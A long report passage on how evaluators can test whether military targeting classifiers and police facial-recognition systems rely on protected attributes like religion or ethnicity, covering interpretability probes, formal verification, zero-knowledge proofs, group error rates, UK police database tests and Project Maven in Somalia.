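Belrose and colleagues explain that a failed probe is strong evidence when the probe is as flexible as the layers after the one it reads. If no such probe can predict the attribute from that layer's activations, the later layers cannot make the output differ between groups. Near the end of the network, little calculation remains, so a fairly simple probe may be enough. But probing only a late layer can miss how the network used the attribute earlier. A classifier that infers religion from home district and then flags an equal share of each religion for different reasons may have no trace of religion in its final score. A probe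 of an earlier layer could find the inference, which comparing flag rates would miss.

Instead of probing for one attribute, researchers can divide the network into parts and work out what each part represents. The AI company Anthropic (2023) argued that single neurons, which each produce one activation, are not a natural unit for human understanding. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that approximate the activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Because the approximation leaves out some of the information in the activations, it could miss an attribute.

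Single neurons may be more useful than this history suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's calculations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features from sparse autoencoders. Neurons are parts of the network itself, so an evaluator who works with them avoids the autoencoder's approximation. But the evaluator still has to recognise what each neuron responds to, and could easily miss an attribute spread thinly across thousands of them.

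Some information also does not lie along a single direction. *the world inside neural networks*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, describes networks that arrange days of the week in a loop and years along a curve. If a classifier represented age or home region this way, erasing one direction would remove only part of the information, and the output might stay the same even though the classifier used the rest.

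The evaluator can measure how often a search fails by planting a known dependence for it to find, as with a counterfactual test. Brown and colleagues did this by removing cases from their data until patients with fluid around the lungs were 11 years older on average than the others. The absolute correlation between how strongly a model encoded age and how unfair it was rose from 0.22 to 0.67. In data with no age difference, they found no significant correlation.

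The evaluator could train some copies of a targeting classifier to rely on religion and others not to, then have a separate team search all of them for that reliance. Suppose the team detects it in 80 percent of the copies that rely on religion and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the others. If the evaluator had thought there was a 50 percent chance that the real classifier relied on religion, a search that found no reliance would lower that chance to about 18 percent. If the team detected 95 percent of the copies that rely on religion, with the same false alarm rate, the chance would fall to about 5 percent.

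These figures assume that the real classifier represents religion in much the same way as the copies do. A developer who wanted to hide that representation could train the classifier against the same search until the search found nothing.

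## Mathematical proof that an attribute has no effect

Tests cover only some of the records a classifier could receive, so a prohibited attribute such as religion could still change the output for the rest. A mathematical proof can cover every possible record. Researchers have produced such proofs for small neural networks that use tabular data, but only for a narrow definition of "no effect".

### One property, two copies

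Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, define the property as

> f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂) for every x and every pair s₁, s₂

where *f* is the classifier, *s* the protected attribute and *x* everything else in the record. Computer scientists usually call this individual fairness. It means that the classifier has no direct dependence on the attribute for any possible record.

Most verification software checks properties of a single run of a network, such as whether any input in a given range produces a score above 80. Individual fairness involves comparing two runs, so researchers join two copies of the classifier into one larger network. Both copies receive the same *x*, but each has its own value of *s*, and a final step outputs 1 if the copies disagree and 0 if they agree. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025) prove in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* that the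 classifier violates individual fairness if and only if some input makes the larger network output 1.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network scores people on two inputs: *x*, the number of calls they made at night last week, from 0 to 10, and *s*, their recorded religion, which is 1 for a minority and 0 for everyone else. It has two neurons and flags anyone who scores 3 or more:

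> h₁ = max(0, x + 2s − 4)
>
> h₂ = max(0, 2s)
>
> score = h₁ − h₂

Each neuron outputs either zero ("off") or the sum inside the brackets ("on"). This function, called ReLU, is common in neural networks. Once an evaluator fixes which neurons are on, only linear equations remain.

In the copy with *s* = 0, h₂ is 0 and h₁ turns on above four calls. In the copy with *s* = 1, h₂ is 2 and h₁ turns on above two calls. That leaves four combinations to check:

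| h₁ if s = 0 | h₁ if s = 1 | Calls | Score if s = 0 | Score if s = 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 to 2 | 0 | −2 | Neither copy flags |
| Off | On | 3 or 4 | 0 | x − 4 | Neither copy flags |
| On | On | 5 to 10 | x − 4 | x − 4 | The copies agree |
| On | Off | None | – | – | Impossible |

The table proves that religion never changes a flag, but it also shows that religion changes the score of anyone with fewer than four calls.

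Suppose that retraining changes the second neuron to max(0, s). A minority member with six calls then scores 3, while anyone else with six calls scores 2, so the network flags only the minority member. This pair is a counterexample to the property, and anyone who can query the classifier can confirm it by running both records.

### Solvers and intervals

A constraint solver automates this kind of table. Given a list of equations and inequalities, it either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, use a version called mixed-integer linear programming, with a 0-or-1 variable for each neuron to record whether it is on. Their solver looks for the largest difference between the two copies' outputs. They treat a network as fair if that difference is at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

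The number of combinations doubles with every neuron. Two copies of a 100-neuron network have 200 neurons in total, and so about 10⁶⁰ combinations. A solver can rule out many at once, as with the impossible row in the table, but it may still run out of time. The result is therefore a proof, a counterexample or no decision.

Interval methods are faster because they do not check each combination. They start with the range of each input and calculate the range of each neuron, layer by layer. In the original tiny network, suppose a group of people made 8 to 10 calls and *s* can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Then h₁ lies between 4 and 8 and h₂ between 0 and 2, so the method puts the score between 2 and 8. This range extends to both sides of the threshold of 3, so the method cannot prove that the network treats all these people alike. Their actual scores all lie between 4 and 6, and the network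 flags them all.

The calculated range is too wide because it pairs the lowest value of h₁, which requires *s* = 0, with the highest value of h₂, which requires *s* = 1. Calculating the ranges separately for each religion solves the problem here. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general remedy, tracking how each neuron depends on the inputs so that the two appearances of 2*s* cancel. An interval method can fail to prove a true property, but any property it does prove is true if its calculations are correct.

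### One region, all inputs or a population

A local proof covers one region of inputs, such as a single man's record with every possible religion, perhaps allowing small changes in his other features. It could show whether religion caused him to be flagged, but not whether it caused his neighbour to be flagged. A global proof covers every record within the permitted ranges.

A probabilistic guarantee, such as the bound from random paired tests, limits how often the property fails in a particular population, so it can become outdated when that population changes. A global proof has a considerable advantage in war because it does not depend on who lives in an area. It remains valid after a wave of displacement as long as the new records stay within the permitted ranges.

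A single violation disproves a global claim, even if no real person could have the record involved. A solver might find a counterexample with 6.5 night calls unless the evaluator restricts call counts to whole numbers. Akash and colleagues wrote rules to exclude combinations such as a woman recorded as a husband. An evaluator should set such rules before running the solver, because a developer who has already seen an embarrassing counterexample has a reason to call it unrealistic.

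### What solvers have found

Sumon Biswas and Hridesh Rajan published Fairify, an early verifier for this property in neural networks, in 2023. It partitions the possible inputs, simplifies the network within each partition and passes the resulting questions to a solver. Fairify and most later tools use public datasets, including US census records for predicting income, a bank's marketing records and German credit applications. None of the networks in the following table is a targeting classifier.

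| Test | Networks | Verified | Falsified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairify, on trained networks | 25 | 0 | 19 | 6 |
| Huang and colleagues, on the same benchmark | 25 | 0 | 23 | 2 |
| Huang and colleagues, on networks altered to ignore age | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Zhang and Sun, on networks before training | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Fairify was slow even on fairly small networks. Zhang and Sun describe one census network for which it finished only 21 of 16,000 partitions in almost three hours. It found counterexamples in 15 of those 21, which was more than enough to disprove the property but far from a full account of where the network was unfair.

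Huang and colleagues used a solver to guide tests. Their software runs a real record through the network, identifies which neurons are on, and uses the solver to find a new value of the protected attribute that would change which ones are on. It repeats this until the output changes or no options remain. This method found counterexamples in five networks where Fairify had found none, and Fairify found one that this method had missed. Together, the two tools found counterexamples in 24 of the 25 networks.

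For four of the bank networks, random tests had estimated that 0 percent of outputs changed with age, but the solver-guided search still found changes. Such violations may be very rare, so a counterexample proves that an attribute can affect the output, but not that it affects many people.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether their two-copy method could recognise a fair network. They took five credit networks and set to zero every weight leading from the age input, so age could not affect the output. The software verified two of them, one only two seconds before the 30-minute limit, and reached no decision on the other three. Anyone who inspected the weights could have confirmed almost immediately that all five ignored age. A timeout is therefore not evidence that a network is fair or unfair.

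Akash and colleagues seem to have blurred the distinction between finding no counterexample and proving that none exists. They examined 20 networks with 10 to 318 neurons and found counterexamples in 18. They report the other two, both trained on bank data, as certified fair, although their own results list violations that Fairify found in both. They acknowledge that their certification depends on a time limit and the choice of starting records. An evaluator who receives such a certificate should ask whether the solver finished its search, and should run the same query on a different solver.

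Akash and colleagues' main contribution is a measure of how badly a network violates the property. They divide the output scale into 20 bands and count how many one record can reach when only its protected attributes change. In six of the 12 census networks, the worst records could reach all 20, so changing protected attributes alone could move the prediction from one end of the scale to the other. The worst cases can be hard to find. In another census network, only about four of 2,245 counterexamples reached that network's maximum of 19 bands.

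They then trained a decision tree to describe where these extreme cases occur, for example among unmarried people in certain jobs who work long hours. A developer can use the description to stop the classifier from scoring people who fit it. An army could send those cases to an analyst without a score. Retraining the networks on the counterexamples was less reliable, because it often increased the maximum number of bands even when it reduced the number of violations.

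### Training and repairing networks

Because trained networks are so hard to verify, Zhang and Sun start with an untrained network that is fair and try to keep it fair during training. They give the network small random weights and use Fairify to prove that the protected attribute has no effect. During training, their algorithm sometimes replaces a person's recorded attribute with a random alternative, at a rate chosen so that, on average, the attribute does not shift the weights.

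They tested this on six datasets of 1,000 to 218,415 records, covering income, banking, credit, reoffending, health, and law students' bar exams. The main networks had 124 hidden neurons, and the largest had about 8.4 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Fairify verified all six starting networks in 2 to 38 minutes each. After training, changing the protected attribute did not alter the output for any test record. With ordinary training, changing the recorded gender altered the law student network's output in 74 percent of test cases. Accuracy was on average about 0.7 percentage points lower than with ordinary training, but on the reoffending data it fell from 72.5 to 67.8 percent.

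The evidence does not quite support Zhang and Sun's description of the finished networks as formally proven fair. Their argument concerns the *expected* change in the weights and relies on an approximation that is accurate only for small training steps. Small errors could accumulate over thousands of steps. They ran the verifier only on the networks before training and checked the trained ones on test records. A buyer should therefore treat such a network as promising but still have a verifier check the final version.

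Ma and colleagues repair a network that is already biased:

1. Choose 100 training records and define a neighbourhood around each, containing every value of the protected attribute.
2. Use interval methods to calculate how much the network's internal features vary within each neighbourhood, and adjust the weights to reduce this variation.
3. Use a solver to find the smallest change to the final layer that gives everyone in a neighbourhood the same classification.

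The solver's solution comes with a proof for all 100 neighbourhoods. Ma and colleagues tested the method on nine combinations of dataset and attribute, using four datasets. Across the full datasets, the average share of records whose classification depended on the attribute fell from 10.56 to 0.43 percent. Repair took 18 seconds on average and reduced accuracy by 2.27 percentage points.

The improvement outside the 100 neighbourhoods has been measured but not proven. After the repair, age could still change the classification of 0.83 percent of people in the census data, about 400 of the 48,842 records. An army could use the method to fix a known problem without the full training data, because the repair needs only a few hundred of the original records. The method also works with a broader definition of similar people, for example one that lets their weekly working hours differ by one.

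### What the property leaves out

A developer can ensure direct independence without a solver by deleting the protected attribute from the inputs. The prepaid-phone classifier has no data on who is a migrant, so it meets this standard even though its false positive rate is much higher for migrants. Formal proof of direct independence is therefore most useful when a buyer receives a finished model that still takes the attribute as an input.

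An evaluator could strengthen the property by letting known proxies change along with the attribute. The solver would then have to show that the output stays the same for any two records that differ only in religion, home district and place of worship. A classifier could pass only by ignoring all three features, even where home district was useful evidence for other reasons. The proof would cover only the proxies on the evaluator's list, so if nobody had thought to include prepaid phones, the classifier could pass and still rely on them.

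Datta and colleagues offer a way to search for proxies that nobody has listed. Their algorithm works on a classifier written as a program of arithmetic and "if–then" steps:

1. List every expression in the program, such as "home district is 3 or 7", and every place where it occurs.
2. Calculate its result for a sample of people whose protected attribute is known.
3. Measure how strongly the result is associated with the attribute and how much it influences the final output.
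4. Return every expression that reaches both thresholds, together with its place in the program.

If the algorithm returns "home district is 3 or 7", a reviewer can ask why the program singles out those two districts, without having to reject every use of location. If the reviewer considers that use inappropriate, a second algorithm can remove it, even if nobody knows how the developer trained the model.

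Datta and colleagues proved that the search returns every expression that meets their definition of proxy use and no others. The proof assumes that the population is known exactly, but in practice an evaluator has to estimate both measures from a sample. By the formula they use, estimating the influence of one expression to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence takes about 18,400 random pairs of people.

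There can also be too many expressions to check. In a score that adds up 20 terms, any subset of the terms could act as a proxy, so there are more than a million partial sums to check. With 300 terms, the number of partial sums has 91 digits. The method therefore suits small decision trees and short scoring formulas better than large networks.

Images present a more basic problem because, unlike "the same record with a different religion" in a table, "the same photograph with a different ethnicity" has no agreed formula, so a solver has no precise property to prove. An evaluator could define pairs of photographs with image-editing software, but the proof would then cover whatever the software changes, including makeup it removes by accident. Proving that tiny pixel changes do not affect the output would not help either, because photographs of people of different ethnicities differ by much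 more than that.

Image classifiers are also much larger than the networks that solvers have handled. The second-to-last layer of DenseNet-121, the medical imaging network, alone has 1,024 activations, more than three times the number of neurons in the largest network that Akash and colleagues examined. Even when a solver finishes, its proof applies to a mathematical description of the classifier, and Huang and colleagues caution that the software running the classifier may round numbers differently.

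### Proofs about a secret model

An army that refuses to disclose its classifier could still prove some facts about it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. For a classifier, it could work as follows:

1. The developer publishes a *commitment*, a code calculated from the model's weights. It does not reveal the weights, and the developer cannot later pass off different weights as the committed ones.
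2. The developer produces a proof that the committed model meets a stated fairness test.
3. An outsider checks the proof against the commitment.
4. Whenever the classifier scores someone, the operator produces another proof that the committed model generated that score.

The main obstacle has been the time it takes to prove each run of the model. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an earlier scheme, which had to prove thousands of runs, would take 343,000 seconds (about four days) to certify a network with 62,000 parameters. FairZK certified one with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds.

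The software calculates an upper bound on the gap between the groups' average outputs without running the model on any individual cases. It uses the model's weights, how far apart the groups' averages are on each feature, and how far individuals differ from their group's average. Each layer can magnify a difference only by a limited factor, which the software calculates from the weights. It then combines these limits with the information about the groups to get the upper bound.

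Zhang and colleagues treat this gap as the difference in how often the model gives each group a positive decision. That is correct if the output is the probability of a positive decision, but it can be wrong if the system applies a fixed threshold to the output. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of a second group scores 0.1 and half scores 0.9. Both groups average 0.5, but with a threshold of 0.8 the system flags nobody in the first group and half of the second.

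FairZK also covers only fully connected networks, a simple design in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The population figures can come from a census, which may be badly out of date in a war zone, or from a private dataset, which the outsider has to trust. Even if the rates were equal, the classifier could still be using proxies for a prohibited attribute.

*FairProof* (2024) comes closer to the property Zhang and Sun define. For each record, it certifies how fair the model is around that record and proves that the same committed model handles every record. But these guarantees are local, and the proofs are slow to produce. Zhang and colleagues report that producing one took several minutes for a network with just 130 parameters.

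*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) presents OATH, which certifies fairness between groups and then checks that the committed model answers "the vast majority" of queries. For a targeting classifier, the remaining queries could still matter, because a dishonest operator who used a different model for 1 percent of 37,000 flags would affect 370 people.

Proving individual outputs is still slow for large models. The most recent scheme that Zhang and colleagues cite took up to 15 minutes to prove one output of a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving 37,000 flags one after another would take more than a year. An inspector could instead ask for proofs of a random sample, as long as the operator had to keep every input and output and could not predict which ones the inspector would choose.

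The commitment should include the threshold as well as the weights, or the operator could lower the threshold unnoticed. Every retraining would require a new commitment and certificate. Someone outside the chain of command would also have to check the proofs, because people whom an army scores in secret never receive a result to verify. Even then, the proof would establish only that the committed model produced a particular score from a particular record. It could not show that the record was true or that an officer followed the score.

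## Error rates by group

An evaluator can calculate a classifier's error rate for each group without access to the model, using only its outputs, the correct classification for each person and each person's group. Error rates measure harm more directly than formal proofs and counterfactual tests, which examine how the classifier produces its output, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it relies on a protected attribute.

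### What a gap means

Suppose a camera system wrongly flags 4 percent of the civilians in one ethnic group and 1 percent in another. Civilians in the first group face four times the risk of being wrongly flagged, whatever the cause. The network may have inferred their ethnicity and raised their scores. They may also live in a valley where haze blurs the footage, or the developer may have trained the network on few pictures of them. A gap that is not due to chance shows that something associated with the group affects the output among civilians, but not that the classifier infers ethnicity or that the gap would remain if the footage were equally clear.

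Equal error rates across groups do not rule out reliance on a prohibited attribute either. For example, a classifier that infers religion from home district can still wrongly flag the same share of civilians in each religious group.

Error rates also leave out how often the police use the software on each group. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), ethnic minority people made up 24 percent of the people South Wales Police officers selected for face scans in 2025, but about 7 percent of the population. Even if the software made mistakes equally often for everyone, ethnic minority residents would have about four times as many false matches per head as other residents.

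### Why the rates cannot all be equal

The hit rate is the share of true targets that a classifier flags. If *p* is the share of true targets in a group of *N* people, the classifier correctly flags hit rate × *p* × *N* of them. Its precision then determines the number of wrong flags, because each correct flag comes with (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the number of people who are not targets, (1 − *p*) × *N*, gives

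> false positive rate = hit rate × [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision]

Suppose 1 percent of group A and 2 percent of group B are true targets, and the classifier's hit rate and precision are both 80 percent in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| True targets | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 800 | 1,600 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 400 |
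| False positive rate | 0.20% | 0.41% |

An innocent member of group B is about twice as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of the other group. The ratio is (0.02/0.98) ÷ (0.01/0.99), or 2.02. It stays the same for any hit rate and precision that the groups share, unless the classifier makes no false positives.

A developer could bring group B's false positive rate down to group A's, but the groups would then differ in precision or hit rate. If the hit rate stayed at 80 percent in both groups, precision in group B would have to rise to 89 percent, so a flag would be less reliable for members of group A than for members of group B. If precision stayed at 80 percent, the classifier could find only 40 percent of the targets in group B. An officer needs to know the precision to judge how much doubt a flag leaves, while the false positive rate matters more to an innocent person who wants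 to know their risk of being flagged.

The identity also limits how much of a gap in false positive rates a developer can attribute to different shares of targets. With equal precision and hit rates, a fourfold gap would require shares of, for example, 1 percent and nearly 4 percent. In the prepaid-phone example both groups had the same share of fighters, so differing shares explain none of the gap. The shares must also come from an independent source. If police estimate them from arrests and have searched one group more often, the estimate will make that group's higher false positive rate look justified.

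### The UK's police database

Evaluators can test facial recognition on volunteers, whose identities they know. The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the Cognitec software that police use to search the Police National Database for people in CCTV stills, phone footage and similar images (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). The test used 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally by sex and among Asian, Black and white people.

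The database contained another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches, and the software should have found it. In 3,914 searches the database contained no other photograph of the volunteer, so any match above the threshold was false. The hit rate below is for all volunteers, and the other columns show the share of searches that produced a false match.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False, all | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
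|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 5.5 percent for Black volunteers, 4.0 percent for Asian volunteers and 0.04 percent for white volunteers. Reporting by ethnicity alone would have hidden the higher rate among Black women, which was 9.9 percent. Only 60 Black women took part, so that rate is uncertain by about five percentage points either way, but the difference from Black men is far too large to be due to chance.

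At 0.90 the false matches disappeared, and the groups instead differed in hit rate, which was 98 percent for Asian, 91 percent for white and 87 percent for Black volunteers. The test does not establish why the rates differ or prove that the software represents race.

A false match in such a search harms the person in the database whom the software wrongly suggests. That person usually belongs to the same group as the person in the submitted image. The laboratory therefore estimated which groups the top false candidates would come from if submitted images followed the demographics of police arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 9 percent of those candidates, compared with 1 percent of arrests in the figures the laboratory used. White men would be 29 percent of the candidates, compared with 69 percent of arrests.

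### What the police did

The Home Office received the first findings in March 2024, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced possible matches fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the order the following month. The police lead for the database said they had reversed it "to best protect the public", according to DESIblitz.

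The fall from 56 to 14 percent includes false matches, so it doesn't measure how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced correct matches by only seven percentage points. But the test used generally good photographs, and the loss could be much larger with blurred CCTV images. To defend their choice, the police would have needed to count how many of the lost matches were correct.

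The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports a hit rate above 99 percent at the police setting. In the laboratory's results, a hit rate that high corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are significant.

The Home Office published the results in December 2025. The UK's data regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office. The police reissued their training and guidance, which require a trained user and an investigator to check every match. The Home Office bought a replacement algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

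In November 2026, the inspectorate found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to a Guardian report relayed by Bot Mutiny. Some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and had to be followed up before any arrest, and some made too few further enquiries. The human check that police had offered as the safeguard against the bias was therefore unreliable. Earlier that month, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) had announced new legislation and an independent watchdog.

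### How a small test can find equality

In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the replacement algorithm made no errors for any group at thresholds between 3052 and 3981 on its own scale. Outside that range, results differed by group. At a threshold of 7727, for example, the hit rate was 95 percent for Black men and 90 percent for Black women.

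This result is much better than Cognitec's, but the test used the same 401 people. If none of 60 Black women is falsely matched, up to about 5 percent of Black women could still be, at 95 percent confidence. Testing more women adds more information than submitting several photographs of each woman, because a person who resembles someone in the database is likely to be falsely matched in every photograph.

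A few people can strongly affect the error rates measured for a group. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the software on volunteers who had walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, usually ten times each. At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the software found 89 percent of those on the watch list and gave seven false alerts. An Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman caused all seven, and the group averages imply that the woman alone caused five.

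The laboratory judged the software equitable at this threshold because the differences were not statistically significant. But with only three people affected, a test was unlikely to find a significant difference. At a threshold of 50, ten people triggered 21 false alerts, and the difference was significant. The rates were 1.71 percent for Black volunteers, 0.20 percent for Asian volunteers and zero for white volunteers. The inequality most likely also exists at 55 but is too rare to detect among 401 people.

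The verdict also depends on the length of the watch list. The laboratory tested with 180,000 photographs and assumed that a small false positive rate falls in proportion to the list's length. At a threshold of 50 and with a list of 18,000, it called the software inequitable because Black women's expected rate exceeded the police guideline of 1 in 1,000. With a list of 1,800, their expected rate would be about 1 in 3,700, so the laboratory called the same software equitable. The shorter list would cause fewer false alerts for Black women, but they would be just as overrepresented among the people falsely flagged.

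By the same reasoning, false matches would be more common in searches of the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody images, roughly 100 times as many as the test. If every extra photograph adds the same small chance of a false match, Cognitec's overall rate of 0.2 percent at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to about 19 percent. Police who choose a threshold from the table could get far more false matches than they expect.

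Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the tested version dates from 2020 and that Cognitec has since updated it several times. But differences between groups are not confined to old software. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that they persisted in the US standards agency's September 2026 results. Essex Police had paused live facial recognition over possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

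### When nobody learns who was a fighter

Unlike the laboratory, which knew who every volunteer was, an army often never learns whether a person it flagged was a fighter, and it rarely investigates people it did not flag. It can estimate precision from a sample of flagged people, as Israeli intelligence reportedly did with Lavender. To estimate the hit rate and the false positive rate, it also needs to know which unflagged people were fighters.

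Armies usually test a classifier against analysts' judgements rather than the truth. Suppose a minority and another group each have 10,000 people, including 100 fighters. Analysts label every fighter correctly, but they also label as fighters 100 innocent men in the minority who visit a certain shrine. A classifier that reproduces these labels perfectly flags 200 people in the minority and 100 in the other group. Measured against the labels, it has no false positives in either group, but half of the people it flags in the minority are innocent. A better classifier that flagged only the real fighters would seem to miss half of the minority's fighters, and so would score worse on the test.

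The same labels distort other checks. They would make shrine visits appear to predict who is a fighter even within the minority, which is the usual evidence that an indicator is more than a proxy for religion. A counterfactual test would still show that removing the shrine visits removes the flag, because it compares outputs only with each other, but it could not show that the men were innocent.

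An army can also corrupt the labels after a strike by recording the dead as combatants unless somebody proves otherwise. Suppose it kills 100 flagged people in each of two regions, and 30 in each are civilians. Journalists can reach only the first region, where they prove that 15 of the dead were civilians. The classifier's recorded precision is 85 percent in the first region and 100 percent in the second, although the true figure is 70 percent in both. If the army trains the next version on these records, that version will learn to classify people like the mislabeled civilians as combatants.

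US records from Somalia show that this concern is realistic. The Intercept (2019) described a case in which the military classed a dead person as a terrorist, without explaining why, though the person was apparently not even "associated" with al-Shabaab, the main insurgent group. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, estimates in *US Forces in Somalia* that US actions since 2007 have killed 91 to 167 civilians, while US forces have confirmed five. Independent counts differ too. Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025) cites the think tank New America, which counted 6 to 31 civilian deaths in 219 strikes during President Trump's first term. An evaluator would get very different error rates depending on which count they treated as true.

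### Project Maven in Somalia

On 18 November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an investigation of what happened to civilians in Somalia after the US military introduced Project Maven there. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) cites the journalist Katrina Manson's reporting that the military did so in December 2017 and first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. The investigation compares Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Airwars compiles these records from US military statements, news reports, social media, photographs, videos and internal military documents (The Intercept, 2020).

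Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 in 64 to 31 in 153, a difference that could be due to chance. The investigation's four-year total of 104 deaths exceeds the lower estimate of 91 in Airwars' archived database for the whole period since 2007, so the investigation presumably includes more of the disputed strikes.

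The rules for strikes in Somalia also changed. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of the country as areas of active hostilities. Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration loosened those requirements and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The new rules applied for the last nine months of the "before" period and all of the "after" period, so simply comparing the two periods cannot separate the rules' effect from Maven's. Comparing strikes with and without Maven's help could separate them better, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

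Bot Mutiny found no response from the Pentagon in the article. Palantir, which supplies the Maven Smart System, told the investigators that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the reported reply contains no figures. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), The Intercept's version of the investigation, concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The counts support that conclusion, but they do not show that Maven increased the harm.

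The counts of civilian deaths are even less informative about the classifier itself, because they combine deaths with different causes. A civilian may die because the software misclassified them as a fighter, because nobody noticed them near a real target, or because a commander knew they were there and judged the harm proportionate. The counts also do not compare rates between clans or religious groups, so they cannot show whether any group suffered more errors, let alone whether Maven relied on group membership.

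A strike that Shabibi describes illustrates the lack of ground truth. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers driving home. Maven was correct that there was a vehicle, but whether the men were lawful targets was a separate judgement, and the US military rejected Barakat's claim. A dataset built from the military's findings would therefore record no error.

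### Civilians whom the software misses

SIPRI also expects bias to harm civilians when a system fails to detect them, which testing only for false targets would miss. Its example is a system trained without images of people in wheelchairs. Suppose software that counts the people near a target detects 95 percent of one group and 70 percent of another. If 20 civilians are present, the commander will expect about 19 if they are from the first group and 14 if they are from the second. In the second case, the commander may approve a strike that a correct count would have ruled out.

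The dangerous error for this software is missing a person, so evaluators should compare detection rates across groups. The software is also easier to test than a classifier that looks for fighters, because an evaluator can ask volunteers to stand, sit or use wheelchairs in front of a drone camera and count them without knowing anyone's allegiance.

Testers can also use known civilians to measure the false positive rate of a classifier that looks for fighters, since the calculation does not involve any fighters. But those civilians must resemble the people the army will observe. Actors filmed at home are a poor substitute for farmers in a war zone, whose phones, clothes and movements differ in ways that may affect the score.

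### The cost to privacy

Detecting a small gap in error rates requires a large sample. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between the false positive rates of 0.2 and 0.4 percent in the example of groups A and B, an evaluator would need about 12,000 known civilians from each group. The evaluator would have to collect the data the classifier uses on each person, such as phone records and movements, as well as their religion or ethnicity.

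For a small minority, this could mean registering most of its members. The army could later use the register to select targets, or an enemy could capture it. People under occupation may be unable to refuse registration. Even the British test used 180,000 custody photographs of about 116,000 people who had not volunteered. The UK inspectorate found that police had kept some custody images they should have deleted.

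South Wales Police avoided part of this problem in the *Bridges* case by deleting the data of passers-by, but then could not calculate their false positive rate. An army could reduce the conflict between privacy and testing by testing on a few hundred consenting people and having an organisation outside the military hold their records and release only the totals for each group. Such a test could reveal a gap as large as Cognitec's, but would probably miss a twofold difference between rates below 1 percent. That difference could still affect hundreds of people if the army scored a whole population.

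## What a weapons review could accept as evidence

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, most states must examine whether a new weapon is lawful before they use it, but the article does not specify what evidence is enough. A reviewer of a targeting classifier has to decide whether the available tests, proofs and error rates together justify the claim that the classifier does not rely on a prohibited attribute.

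### The duty to review

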